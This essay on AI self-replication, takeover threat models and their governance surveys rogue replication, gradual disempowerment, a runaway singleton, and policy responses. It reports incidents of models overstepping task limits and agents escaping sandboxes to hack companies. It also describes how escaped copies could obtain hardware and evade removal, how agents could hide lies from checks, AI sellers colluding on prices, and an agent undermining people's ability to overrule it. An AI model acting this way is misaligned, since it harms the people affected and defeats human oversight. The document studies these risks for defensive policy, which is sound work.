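The three agents came into conflict because their instructions were incompatible and no one was in charge. Evolution played no part, since the agents had the same weights and so had no inherited differences for selection to act on. An agent did not gain offspring by winning, and none passed anything on to a later run. They did not need to be selfish in the everyday sense either, because each was trying to finish a job that somebody had given it.

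Selection could begin if companies used such results to decide which agents to keep. A manager who saw only that the agent that locked out the others had finished its job would keep it, and might copy its notes and harness to new projects, which could spread the behaviour. A manager who read the logs would probably get rid of the agent.

### What buyers can see, and what they care about

Buyers protect themselves best against harm that they notice and suffer themselves. An agent that deletes its customers' files will lose customers, and a company that fixes the problem will gain them. In such cases competition makes AI systems safer, and the comparison with dogs is a good one.

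Buyers can also discourage lying without catching every lie. Suppose that two agents each complete 60 of 100 jobs. One admits that it failed at the other 40, while the other claims to have completed them all. The buyer gives a point for each job that seems finished and takes away k points for each false claim it discovers. If it discovers a share q of the false claims, lying pays only when

q < 1/(1 + k)

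If the penalty for a discovered lie is one point, the buyer has to catch at least half of all lies to make lying unprofitable. If the penalty is nine points, catching one in ten is enough, and at 99 points, one in a hundred. A buyer who penalises lies heavily therefore doesn't need to check very much.

But this calculation assumes that every lie has some chance of being detected. If no available check can detect some of an agent's false claims, q is zero for those claims and no penalty will deter them. Punishing the detectable ones may even teach the agent, or the company training it, to prefer the undetectable ones. The buyer will then catch fewer lies and may take this as proof of honesty. Graders in training have the same weakness, but their mistakes can affect every copy of the model instead of one customer's jobs.

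Better checks don't help when the buyer benefits from the harm. A shop that buys a pricing agent may know that it keeps prices high by matching competitors' prices, and choose it for that reason. The agent does what the shop wants and the company that sells it does well, but the customers who pay the higher prices have no say in which agent the shop buys.

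## Could self-copying or competing AI systems bring about a catastrophe?

AI systems could cause a catastrophe by spreading beyond anyone's control, by gradually taking over decisions from people, or by producing one system far more powerful than the others. Only the first depends on self-copying, and it has the most experimental evidence. But escaped copies are more likely to do lasting damage than to end human control, because they would have to run on whatever hardware they could rent or steal.

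### The steps of rogue replication

In 2024 METR published a threat model called rogue replication, which Air and colleagues summarise as autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. Such agents would have to escape, earn money, rent or take compute, and survive attempts to remove them. METR was uncertain about these steps but found no decisive barrier to large-scale replication.

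Anyone can run an open-weight model outside its developer's control, but a private model's weights would first have to leave the company's servers. Some recent accidents show that models can act on outside systems when nobody meant them to. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

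Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in a separate exercise at Britain's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the company had told Congress such incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but later backed away from that claim. A configuration error can't explain the British exercise, because the institute deliberately switched on internet access. Still, in all these tests the models had hacking tasks and lacked the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public products, so the results are better evidence that a model can overstep a task's limits than that it would try to escape.

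An escaped copy must then either rent hardware or hijack it. The A100 that ran Qwen3.6-27B rents for one or two dollars an hour, so a copy that rents one has to earn $24 to $48 a day. One competent fraudster could make that much, but a thousand copies would need between $9 million and $18 million a year, and payments on that scale leave records. The worm that Guan and colleagues built avoids this cost by running on hijacked machines, but it has to find machines with suitable GPUs.

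Survival is the step with the least evidence. In Air and colleagues' tests, nobody was trying to find and remove the copies. Guan and colleagues point out that defenders can't stop their worm by removing a single point of control, because it has none. That makes it harder to eradicate than a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that takes orders from one server, but it doesn't show how long the copies would last once people started looking for them.

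Since 2024, models have become much better at copying themselves, while Anthropic and OpenAI have given this ability less weight in their safety rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's policy at first treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards. The 2024 version made it a checkpoint that did not by itself require them, and the 2026 version dropped it from the policy's thresholds. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, so it no longer holds up a model's release. These changes may be reasonable if copying alone can't cause a catastrophe, but whether it can depends partly on how large a population of copies could become.

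### How fast copies multiply and how long they last

Suppose that each copy makes another every 3 days on average and lasts 6 days before somebody deletes it or it loses its machine. It then leaves two copies. If b is the number of copies each one makes per day and d is the chance per day that it disappears, the expected population after t days is

starting number × e^((b − d) × t)

Here b is 1/3 and d is 1/6, so the population doubles about every 4 days. One copy would become a million in about 12 weeks if the copies never ran short of machines. If copies last only 2 days, d is 1/2 and each makes an average of two-thirds of a new copy, so the population halves about every 4 days.

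| Average life of a copy | Copies each one leaves | What happens to the population |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.67 | halves in about 4 days |
| 3 days | 1 | stays level on average |
| 4 days | 1.33 | doubles in about 8 days |
| 6 days | 2 | doubles in about 4 days |
| 12 days | 4 | doubles in about 3 days |

Near the 3-day line, a small change in how quickly defenders find copies decides whether the population grows or disappears. Further down the table, the same effort achieves much less. Cutting the average life of a copy from 12 days to 6 requires much faster detection, but it only lengthens the population's doubling time from 3 days to 4.

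A single purge doesn't help for long either. If defenders delete 90% of the copies and then return to their earlier practices, a population whose copies survive 6 days on average recovers in two weeks. Defenders have to keep average survival below 3 days until no copies remain.

Luck matters most at the start, when the first few copies may all disappear before they reproduce. Even if copies last 6 days on average, a single escaped copy's line has a 50% chance of dying out (d/b, the death rate divided by the birth rate). After ten separate escapes, the chance that every line dies out is less than one in a thousand. The failure of one escape would therefore be weak evidence that the next will fail.

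Growth also slows as machines run out. If half the suitable machines already have a copy, an agent searching at random finds a free one only half as often. If copies last 6 days on average, the population levels off at half the number of suitable machines, so 10,000 machines would support about 5,000 copies. Defenders could prevent growth altogether by securing more than half the machines beforehand, or more than three-quarters if copies last 12 days.

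Better hacking skills and cheap home computers with enough memory for a capable model would raise b. Identity checks at cloud companies and faster security updates would lower it. Monitoring raises d, possibly by a lot, because identical copies tend to leave identical traces, so one new detection rule could remove thousands on the same day. The formula leaves this out because it assumes each disappearance is independent. Copies that had learned different habits would be less vulnerable to a single rule.

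### Defenders, small models and data centres

Defenders can also use AI, and they don't have to break into their own machines to do so. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find and repair flaws before an attacker exploits them. Large organisations could benefit quickly. But a repair helps only where someone installs it, and many of the cheap television boxes and routers that now fill botnets have no one maintaining them. AI defence might keep copies out of hospitals and banks but let them persist indefinitely in neglected devices.

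Models that fit on such devices could do a great deal of harm, despite the objection that they are too weak to threaten anyone. WannaCry, a worm with no intelligence, disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017, and Guan and colleagues put the damage from NotPetya, another worm from that year, at over $10 billion. The models' combined output would be small, however. Two million hijacked television boxes would generate about 4.5 billion tokens a day, and OpenAI can generate more than 2,000 times as much, so a population like that is not going to outthink humanity.

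The largest models need data centres, which are hard to hide and easy to disconnect, so there is good reason to doubt that a leading model could survive for long outside its developer's data centre. But it already runs inside that data centre, where somebody else pays for the electricity and chips. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk of "rogue deployments" at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, meaning agents that run inside a company without its permission. Vermes, in *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*, quotes METR's expectation that such deployments could become substantially more robust within months. They would not have to obtain their own money or hardware, but a company that noticed one could switch off the machines.

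The remaining safeguard is that AI systems depend on chip factories and power stations that people run. This protects people only while that dependence lasts, and firms have good commercial reasons to end it.

### How competition could displace people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe in which no AI system has to escape or plot. Their argument begins with why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. People steer them openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. People also have influence because companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. When the paper was written, consumers accounted for around 70% of spending in the American economy, and workers had received about 60% of its output for over a century.

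This second kind of influence would shrink if AI systems could do the work more cheaply. A company that insists on human approval for every investment would lose business to one that doesn't. People would stop training for jobs that machines might soon do, so fewer people would be able to do them. Companies that profit from automation could also spend some of their profits on lobbying and advertising, weakening the laws and attitudes that might have slowed the process. Hendrycks expects similar pressure to make AI agents selfish, but the process Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen even if AI systems did exactly what their owners asked.

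The mildest outcome is relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose influence. Suppose people receive 90% of all income, and the other 10% goes to businesses that AI systems run for purposes no person chose. If people's income grows 2% a year and the businesses' grows 10%, then after 50 years people are 2.7 times as rich but receive only 17% of the total. Most of what the economy builds is no longer for them. Absolute disempowerment is worse, because people can no longer meet their basic needs. This might happen if AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

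Governments might drift in the same way. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, compares a state funded by AI profits with oil states, which don't depend on taxing their citizens' work. Its claim that most people in such states live in abject poverty is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Both spend heavily on their citizens while giving them little say in government, which looks more like relative disempowerment. Norway is also rich in oil, but it was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This is some evidence that institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them, although Norway still needs its workers.

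Armed forces may face the strongest pressure to adopt AI. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), refusing a superior AI system can look irresponsible to national security officials, yet each system a military adopts makes its operations harder for people to follow. A military mistake could kill many people long before AI displaces most workers.

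### Would people let it happen?

The weakest step in the argument is the last one, from people losing influence to being unable to regain it. The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that limits the damage. Historically, people have interpreted what a new technology was doing to them and organised against it. He expects serious conflict over AI, perhaps before the most advanced systems exist, because people will react to what they think is coming. Local opposition to American data centres is a small example.

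*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a hypothetical scenario showing how resistance to automation could fail. Automation makes life better at first, so few people want to stop it. Governments try to agree on limits, but any country that cheats gains a decisive advantage. By the time the pattern is obvious, switching the systems off would make the economy collapse.

Jedlička is probably right that people will resist, but their power to do so depends on when they start. A strike works if the employer has no other way to get the work done. *How to Count AIs* (2026) predicts that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI whatever happens to their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues are less sure, because they think many governments extended rights and schooling to citizens when those governments needed educated workers and willing soldiers. A government without those needs would have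 less reason to respect an election result it disliked.

Handing over decisions to AI systems might also be good. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, an Alignment Forum essay, argues that people are selfish and often incompetent, that AI systems with the right goals could govern much better, and that it could be a grave mistake not to let them. It also suggests that people might be able to deal with the problems of a gradual process as they emerge. But whether AI systems would govern better depends on whose goals they have. AI officials that faithfully obeyed a president would make it much easier for one person to rule alone, since nobody in the bureaucracy would refuse an illegal order.

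However, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people who delegate work to AI systems could keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling the systems, much as airline passengers choose where to go without flying the plane. On this view, the danger begins when people can no longer change the destination. Nobody knows how much work AI systems would have to take over before that happened. A critical commenter on the LessWrong post of *Gradual Disempowerment* asked for more concrete scenarios and empirical claims, and measuring this would be a good place to start.

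People might lose the ability to overrule AI even without competition between AI systems. *The Veto Variable* (2026) considers a single agent that has to keep people well off but is at a disadvantage when they can overrule it. The agent's best strategy may be to look after people so thoroughly that they keep the formal right to object but lose the capacity to use it.

### One system ahead of all the others

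The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world order in which one agency makes the highest-level decisions and can prevent any threat to its supremacy. A singleton could be a world government or an AI system, and it need not be bad. I. J. Good hoped for something like it when he wanted the United Nations to control the only ultraintelligent machine. The catastrophe would occur if a self-improving AI system became a singleton and its goals conflicted with ours.

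Such a system would first need its improvement to keep accelerating, and the models of research feedback show why that is uncertain. It would then need a lead big enough to matter. If two developers follow the same path, one three months ahead of the other, the size of the leader's advantage depends on the speed of progress. If AI software becomes twice as good every 4.5 months, the leader's software is about 1.6 times as good as its rival's. If it becomes twice as good every two weeks, the leader's is about 90 times as good. A lead that means little today could therefore become decisive during very fast progress, even if the leader works no more cleverly than before.

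The leader might also lose its advantage. Easy copying would help a rogue AI population, but it makes a singleton less likely, because a rival that steals the leader's weights catches up immediately. Rivals can also learn the leader's methods when its employees change jobs or publish their results.

Turning better software into control of the world is the hardest part. The leading system would have to stop other governments, including nuclear-armed ones, from building their own, and it would begin with only the factories and armies that people let it use. It might overcome these obstacles by persuading people to act for it, disabling its rivals' computers, or inventing weapons that nobody else could match. Nobody has shown that an AI system can do any of this on the necessary scale. The comparison of 1.6 with 90 doesn't settle whether one could, because software that is 90 times as efficient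 doesn't give its owner 90 times as much power over a chip factory.

A singleton and gradual disempowerment through competition can't exist at the same time. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, firms and states hand over decisions because their rivals would otherwise overtake them. A singleton has no such rivals, so it doesn't face this pressure. It could act slowly, keep people in charge of some things, or ignore profit. Any harm it did would have to come from its goals rather than from competition.

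Competition could still end with a single company or state winning, and a singleton could break up if its copies developed different goals. But the two situations cannot exist at the same time, so their probabilities for a given date cannot add up to more than 100%. For example, there cannot be a 60% chance that AI rivals will be competing for control of the world in 2040 and also a 60% chance that one AI system will already control it. A policy that reduces one danger may also increase the other. Merging the leading AI projects would reduce the pressure to hand over decisions to AI, but it would make it easier for one system to get too far ahead.

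### METR's judgement of the present risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is one of the most detailed attempts to assess how dangerous current models are. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, where a model's goals or behaviour conflict with what people intend, as "low". The rating was "very low" in its previous report, as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If such misalignment had gone unnoticed, the company thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

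METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) in October. The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

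The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during the company's review.

If the risk is low only because models have limited capabilities, it will rise as they improve. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. This weakens METR's main reason for reassurance, which depends on evaluators being able to tell that a model is still too weak to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic lists a related limitation of its own assessment, that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

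The verdict also covers only Anthropic's models. Even if those were perfectly safe, a criminal could do great harm by deliberately releasing a worm that runs on an open-weight model. A world economy that gradually stopped needing people could also do great harm.

### A nuisance, a disaster or the end of human control

People use the word "catastrophe" for harms that differ enormously in size and in how long they last. The table separates three of them.

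| | What it would look like | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting nuisance | rogue copies commit fraud and take over devices for years | each copy leaves at least one other, somewhere that defenders neglect |
| Disaster | many deaths or enormous losses, followed by recovery | access to systems that many people depend on, or help with a weapon |
| Existential catastrophe | extinction, or a permanent loss of human control | harm that reaches everywhere and that people can never reverse |

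Self-copying AI could become a lasting nuisance more easily than it could cause a catastrophe. Neglected hardware is plentiful, and the main thing missing is a small model that can run on it, copy itself without help, and replace copies that are shut down. The result would resemble today's computer crime, except that arresting the people who started it might not stop it.

Copies could cause a disaster without surviving for long. NotPetya did its $10 billion of damage without lasting for years, and a worm that shut down hospitals or electricity in many countries for a week could kill people even if defenders removed every copy within that week. Such a worm would need much better access than AI systems had in the replication tests, because hospitals and power companies defend their networks, however imperfectly. An AI system could also cause a disaster without copying itself, for instance by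 helping somebody make a biological weapon.

An existential catastrophe must also prevent recovery. Even after a very bad worm, people could disconnect machines, rebuild them from clean backups and go on governing themselves. To prevent that permanently, AI systems would have to keep control of power stations, chip factories and weapons, or keep people working for them, despite opposition from billions of people. A rogue population of AIs on stolen hardware is very far from being able to do this. A singleton could do it if its lead in software gave it real power, and gradual disempowerment could have the same result if people handed over the factories and weapons themselves.

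AI systems' dependence on human workers is better protection against a permanent AI takeover than against human extinction, because the systems wouldn't have to survive the extinction. A system that expected to need people would have a reason to keep them alive, but a badly designed one might not understand that it needed them. A person who wanted to kill everyone could also build a weapon with help from an AI system that had no plans of its own.

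## What could keep replication and self-improvement under human control?

AI companies can make it hard for their largest models to copy themselves, because they control both the weights and the data centres that run them. Nobody has an equally good way to control small open-weight models. Self-improvement is easier to regulate, since only a few companies build the leading models, but each of them fears falling behind if it slows down alone. Most measures against harmful selection have been proposed but not put into practice.

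Breaking any one premise would defeat the evolutionary argument, though preventing selection would do nothing about a worm or a single runaway system.

### Locking up the weights

To keep a private model on their own servers, companies encrypt the weights, restrict who can access them and limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. Anthropic announced limits on outgoing data speed in May 2025. These limits work because large models take a long time to copy over a slow connection. A 5 TB model takes 11 hours to transfer at 1 gigabit per second but would take 46 days at 10 megabits per second, which gives the company time to notice the transfer.

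The limit has to apply to each machine or connection, because the weights are small compared with a company's normal traffic. OpenAI can generate 10 trillion tokens a day, or about 40 TB of text, so a 5 TB weights file is only as large as three hours of output.

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The company has also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

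These barriers are weakest against agents that already work behind them. An agent that fine-tunes a model or repairs a training run needs access to the machines that hold the weights, so companies give more agents this access as they hand more of their research over to them. Sealed test environments can also fail. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed in July that its agents had escaped from such an environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two other companies.

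### Leaving copies nowhere to run

Owners can keep escaped copies off their machines by installing security updates and putting devices that no longer receive updates on a separate network. They don't have to secure every machine, because copies stop multiplying once the machines available to them are scarce enough.

But the owner of a $55 television box has little reason to secure it, since it still plays films while it is being used to attack someone else. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will instead require manufacturers to provide security updates for new connected products, usually for at least five years. The requirement won't change most boxes already in people's homes.

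Cloud companies can make it harder for an AI system to rent hardware by checking who their customers are. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identities of foreign customers. An AI system could get around such checks with a stolen identity, a human accomplice or a careless supplier in another country. Rules that cover only large customers would miss a copy of Qwen3.6-27B, which needs only one GPU. A personality self-replicator doesn't need to rent a GPU because it uses a model that a company sells access to, so that company would have to check its customers.

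### Central control over reproduction

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who wrote the evolvable AI paper, want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under central human control rather than be left to the systems or whoever runs them.

One way to enforce this would be the "signed and revocable agent variants" that Rana and Singh recommend. An authority would digitally sign each approved version of an agent with a secret key. Computers would check the signature before running an agent and refuse any that lacked a valid one, including an approved agent that had since changed. The authority could also withdraw its approval if a version misbehaved. Phone makers already control apps similarly.

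The scheme works only on computers that run the check. An agent that takes over a machine might be able to switch the check off unless the chip enforces it, and most computers have no such chip. Whoever held the key would also have power over every AI system in use, and a government could abuse that power.

Müller and colleagues justify early regulation with the precautionary principle, quoting the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. Under this principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against damage that could be serious or irreversible. They conclude that regulators should plan for the worst outcomes that experts consider possible, which goes further than the declaration. The declaration clearly supports cheap steps such as updating devices, but it gives much weaker support to a worldwide licence requirement for copying software, which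 would be expensive and would stop much harmless work.

### Why open-weight models escape most of these controls

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer restrict access to them. People can run the model on their own computers without passing an identity check, ignore any signature and train away any refusal to replicate. The developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

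Three kinds of protection remain. People can secure the machines a copy might infect, defenders can look for copies that are already running, and the developer can test the model before publishing it. A developer that found its model could replicate would have to withhold it, because it could not restrict the model after release. When testing, the developer would also have to guess what people might add to the model, such as the elaborate harness behind Guan and colleagues' worm.

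An outright ban on publishing capable models would close this gap, but open weights also let outsiders study models and run them without depending on a large company. Even Anthropic, which often warns about such models, says it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" (Willison, 2026). A ban in one country would also do little about models published in another.

### A waiting period before a model helps build the next

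*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and limits on how fast capability grows. According to Parekh, the plan would require a company to assess a leading model when it starts training the model or using it internally, instead of waiting until release. Government or licensed testers could block internal training as well as releases. Oversight before release matters because a model can help build its successor without being released.

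The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. During that time, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Amodei wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding.

A wait does not stop research, because staff can continue with the previous model. If the new model would make research s times as fast as the old one, a wait of W days sets the company back by

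W × (1 − 1/s) days.

| Research speed with the new model | Lost in a 14-day wait | Lost in a 60-day wait | Lost in a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times the old speed | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

A company therefore loses little by waiting when a new model is only slightly better, and loses the most when the model is much better. The wait also sets a minimum time between generations. If each model could build a better one in two weeks, a company could go through 26 generations in a year. With a 90-day wait before each model starts work, it could manage only three or four.

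A company could weaken the rule by improving its models in steps too small to count as "significantly" more capable. The boundary between safety and capability research is also vague. For example, Claude agents worked on a safety problem when they found a better way for a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one, but a better training method can also make a model more capable.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment but still lets a new model do safety and security work during the wait. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times attributes the difference to investors and rivals. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations would take AI beyond human control, in which case the pledge would delay that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days. He thinks a company that might destroy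 the world should stop, whatever its competitors do.

By the same calculation, a 90-day rule would add about a year and a half. Häggström assumes that no progress happens during the waiting days, so both figures are too high if research continues. But even a few extra months could be useful if people had a plan for them. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers. He thinks researchers could now use an extra year or two to study how models go wrong.

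Outsiders also need to know whether a company is waiting. Amodei proposes giving evaluators such as METR the same kind of access as employees, much as some officials work inside banks. The evaluators could then see which model was running an experiment, which would not appear in any public document. But they would still need a reliable way to recognise a dangerous model.

### "Pacing the Frontier" and the charge of regulatory capture

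In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies warned in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that AI could start to improve too fast for people to understand or control, and that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The letter's one request, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, is that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

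The letter calls for the ability to slow down but doesn't specify when to use it. This probably helped it attract people who disagree about how close the danger is. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives signed it, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. He argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments, but businesses with many small custom models cannot (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

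Amodei's plan covers only companies at or near the frontier, so this objection is weaker here than it would be against rules for every AI developer. The waiting period also burdens the leader most, because a rival that is catching up could keep using an older model while the leader waits. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about small models that people can download and modify, and the exemption for smaller companies would leave most of those models outside the plan.

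Other critics accept the need for rules but distrust the person proposing them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and asks whether the industry should police itself. Amodei's later proposal partly addresses this by letting the government or its licensed testers block training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed legislation but considers Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate". He argues that Anthropic's attempt to lead on safety also pushes its rivals to build superintelligence sooner.

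Sacks would rather let companies slow down voluntarily and rely on product liability to discipline them. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also opposes suspending antitrust law to let the companies agree on a pace, which he compares to forming a cartel. Without that suspension, though, an agreement to slow down could be illegal, which would leave each company acting alone again.

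Liability can give a company a reason to supervise its agents closely, as in the example of the two competing firms. But a company can't pay more than it is worth, so once a possible disaster is large enough to bankrupt it, liability gives it little extra reason to prevent a larger one. After an existential catastrophe, there would be no one to sue. It can also be impossible to find the person who released a worm. Amodei therefore wants regulation as well as liability, and Mowshowitz agrees.

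By early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed none of this.

### Changing which systems spread

Hendrycks proposes three ways to counteract harmful selection: giving AI agents better motives, constraining what they can do, and creating institutions that reward cooperation. Each makes up for a weakness in the others. Hendrycks expects that an agent with good motives may lose business to a ruthless one, so good motives alone won't last in a competitive market. Constraints, such as tools that look inside a model for signs of deception, could catch the ruthless agent, but only if they can detect what it is hiding.

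Institutions would have to make cooperation advantageous for AI agents. Hendrycks imagines groups of agents that are collectively strong enough to restrain any selfish member, much as a state restrains violent citizens. The danger is that such a group might cooperate against people. In Anthropic's game, for example, AI sellers cooperated with one another to fix prices at their customers' expense.

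Rana and Singh start with the more practical problem of finding out whether a system is evolving at all. They note that rules such as the EU's AI Act focus on what a model can do and how people intend to use it. A regulator could check both and still miss the point at which separate agents became a population whose members inherit changes and compete.

They would therefore add an evolvability assessment to existing safety checks and require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records. These would show where each version got its prompt, memories, tools and adapters, and which models went into any merge. Investigators could then check whether the versions that spread shared a trait, such as a tendency to hide errors.

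Rana and Singh also propose conditions for releasing an agent:

- it must not obtain cloud computers or deploy itself without supervision;
- it must run in an isolated environment;
- an independent system must log its riskiest actions;
- it must pass shutdown tests that the developer specified in advance, including in situations unlike its training.

The first condition would need careful wording, because starting extra copies is a normal way to handle a heavy workload. A company could allow this by setting a maximum number of copies and a date on which they all expire. The copies could still multiply within those limits, but no lineage could last long enough for selection to change it much.

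Lineage records depend on developers being honest and on people using the official version. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and modifies it at home is unlikely to file one. The records would be most useful inside large companies, which already keep much of this information but mostly have no reason to analyse it as a family tree.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI changed their rules

*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* recounts that the first version of Anthropic's safety policy, from September 2023, treated "early signs of autonomous self-replication ability", as defined by a set of test tasks, as a reason to apply stricter safeguards. Anthropic later replaced the tasks with ones it considered a better test, and acknowledged that people could read the policy as requiring it to change the written rules as well.

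In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this trigger with a checkpoint, which a model would reach by doing a wide range of advanced software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic saw such skills as possible precursors to both replication and automated AI research. Reaching the checkpoint would lead to more testing and preparation, but not automatically to the stricter safeguards. This made some sense, because a model that can copy files on a prepared machine is still far from being able to survive on its own.

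The 2026 version dropped replication from the thresholds. Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as a way to reinforce what had worked, improve what had not, and make the company more transparent and accountable. These general reasons don't explain why replication matters less than before. The timing was also awkward, because in the same month, February 2026, Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which later did best in Air and colleagues' replication tests.

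OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked "model autonomy". Its highest risk level included a model that could survive and replicate in the wild with minimal human instruction, and OpenAI promised not to develop a model further while it remained at that level. The April 2025 version moved replication to a list of research categories, which OpenAI would study but not tie to release decisions. OpenAI judged that these categories did not yet meet all its conditions for tracking, which were that a risk be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either too sudden or too lasting to fix afterwards.

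Difficulty of measurement is a poor reason to leave replication out of OpenAI's tracked categories, since Britain's AI Security Institute published 86 tests for replication in the same month. Severity is a better reason, because a population of small models on stolen hardware would be a nuisance long before it was a catastrophe. OpenAI kept self-improvement as a tracked category. The category's highest level included AI that, for several months in a row, produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

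Both companies therefore came to treat automated research as the more serious danger. That priority is reasonable for a company whose models need a data centre. But a model can gain the ability to copy itself long before it can run a research programme, so a threshold for research gives no warning of self-replication. The companies could restore that warning with little effort by publishing replication results for every new model, even if a high score did not delay its release.

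### European and Chinese rules

The introduction to the EU's AI Act lists models "making copies of themselves" among the possible large-scale risks. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to consider whether a model can replicate or improve itself when they assess such risks. The code also covers security for unreleased weights, but it doesn't forbid the release of a model that can copy itself, and each company sets its own limit for acceptable risk. Meta declined to sign the code, though companies that don't sign must still show that they comply with the Act.

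These duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Qwen3.6-27B, which has already copied itself in tests, has 27 billion weights. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so training a model of that size on 36 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. The European Commission can extend the duties to a model below the threshold, but it would first have to notice the model, and by then people might have downloaded it many times.

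China's 2023 rules for generative AI services deal mainly with content, training data and users' rights, and have no provision on self-replication. A 2024 safety framework from the country's cybersecurity standards committee does warn that AI might acquire outside resources, replicate itself and try to take control from people. But the framework is guidance, so it does not require developers to test for replication before publishing a model's weights. Such a requirement would matter well beyond China, because Chinese companies made the Qwen and GLM models that did most of the copying in the 2026 experiments.
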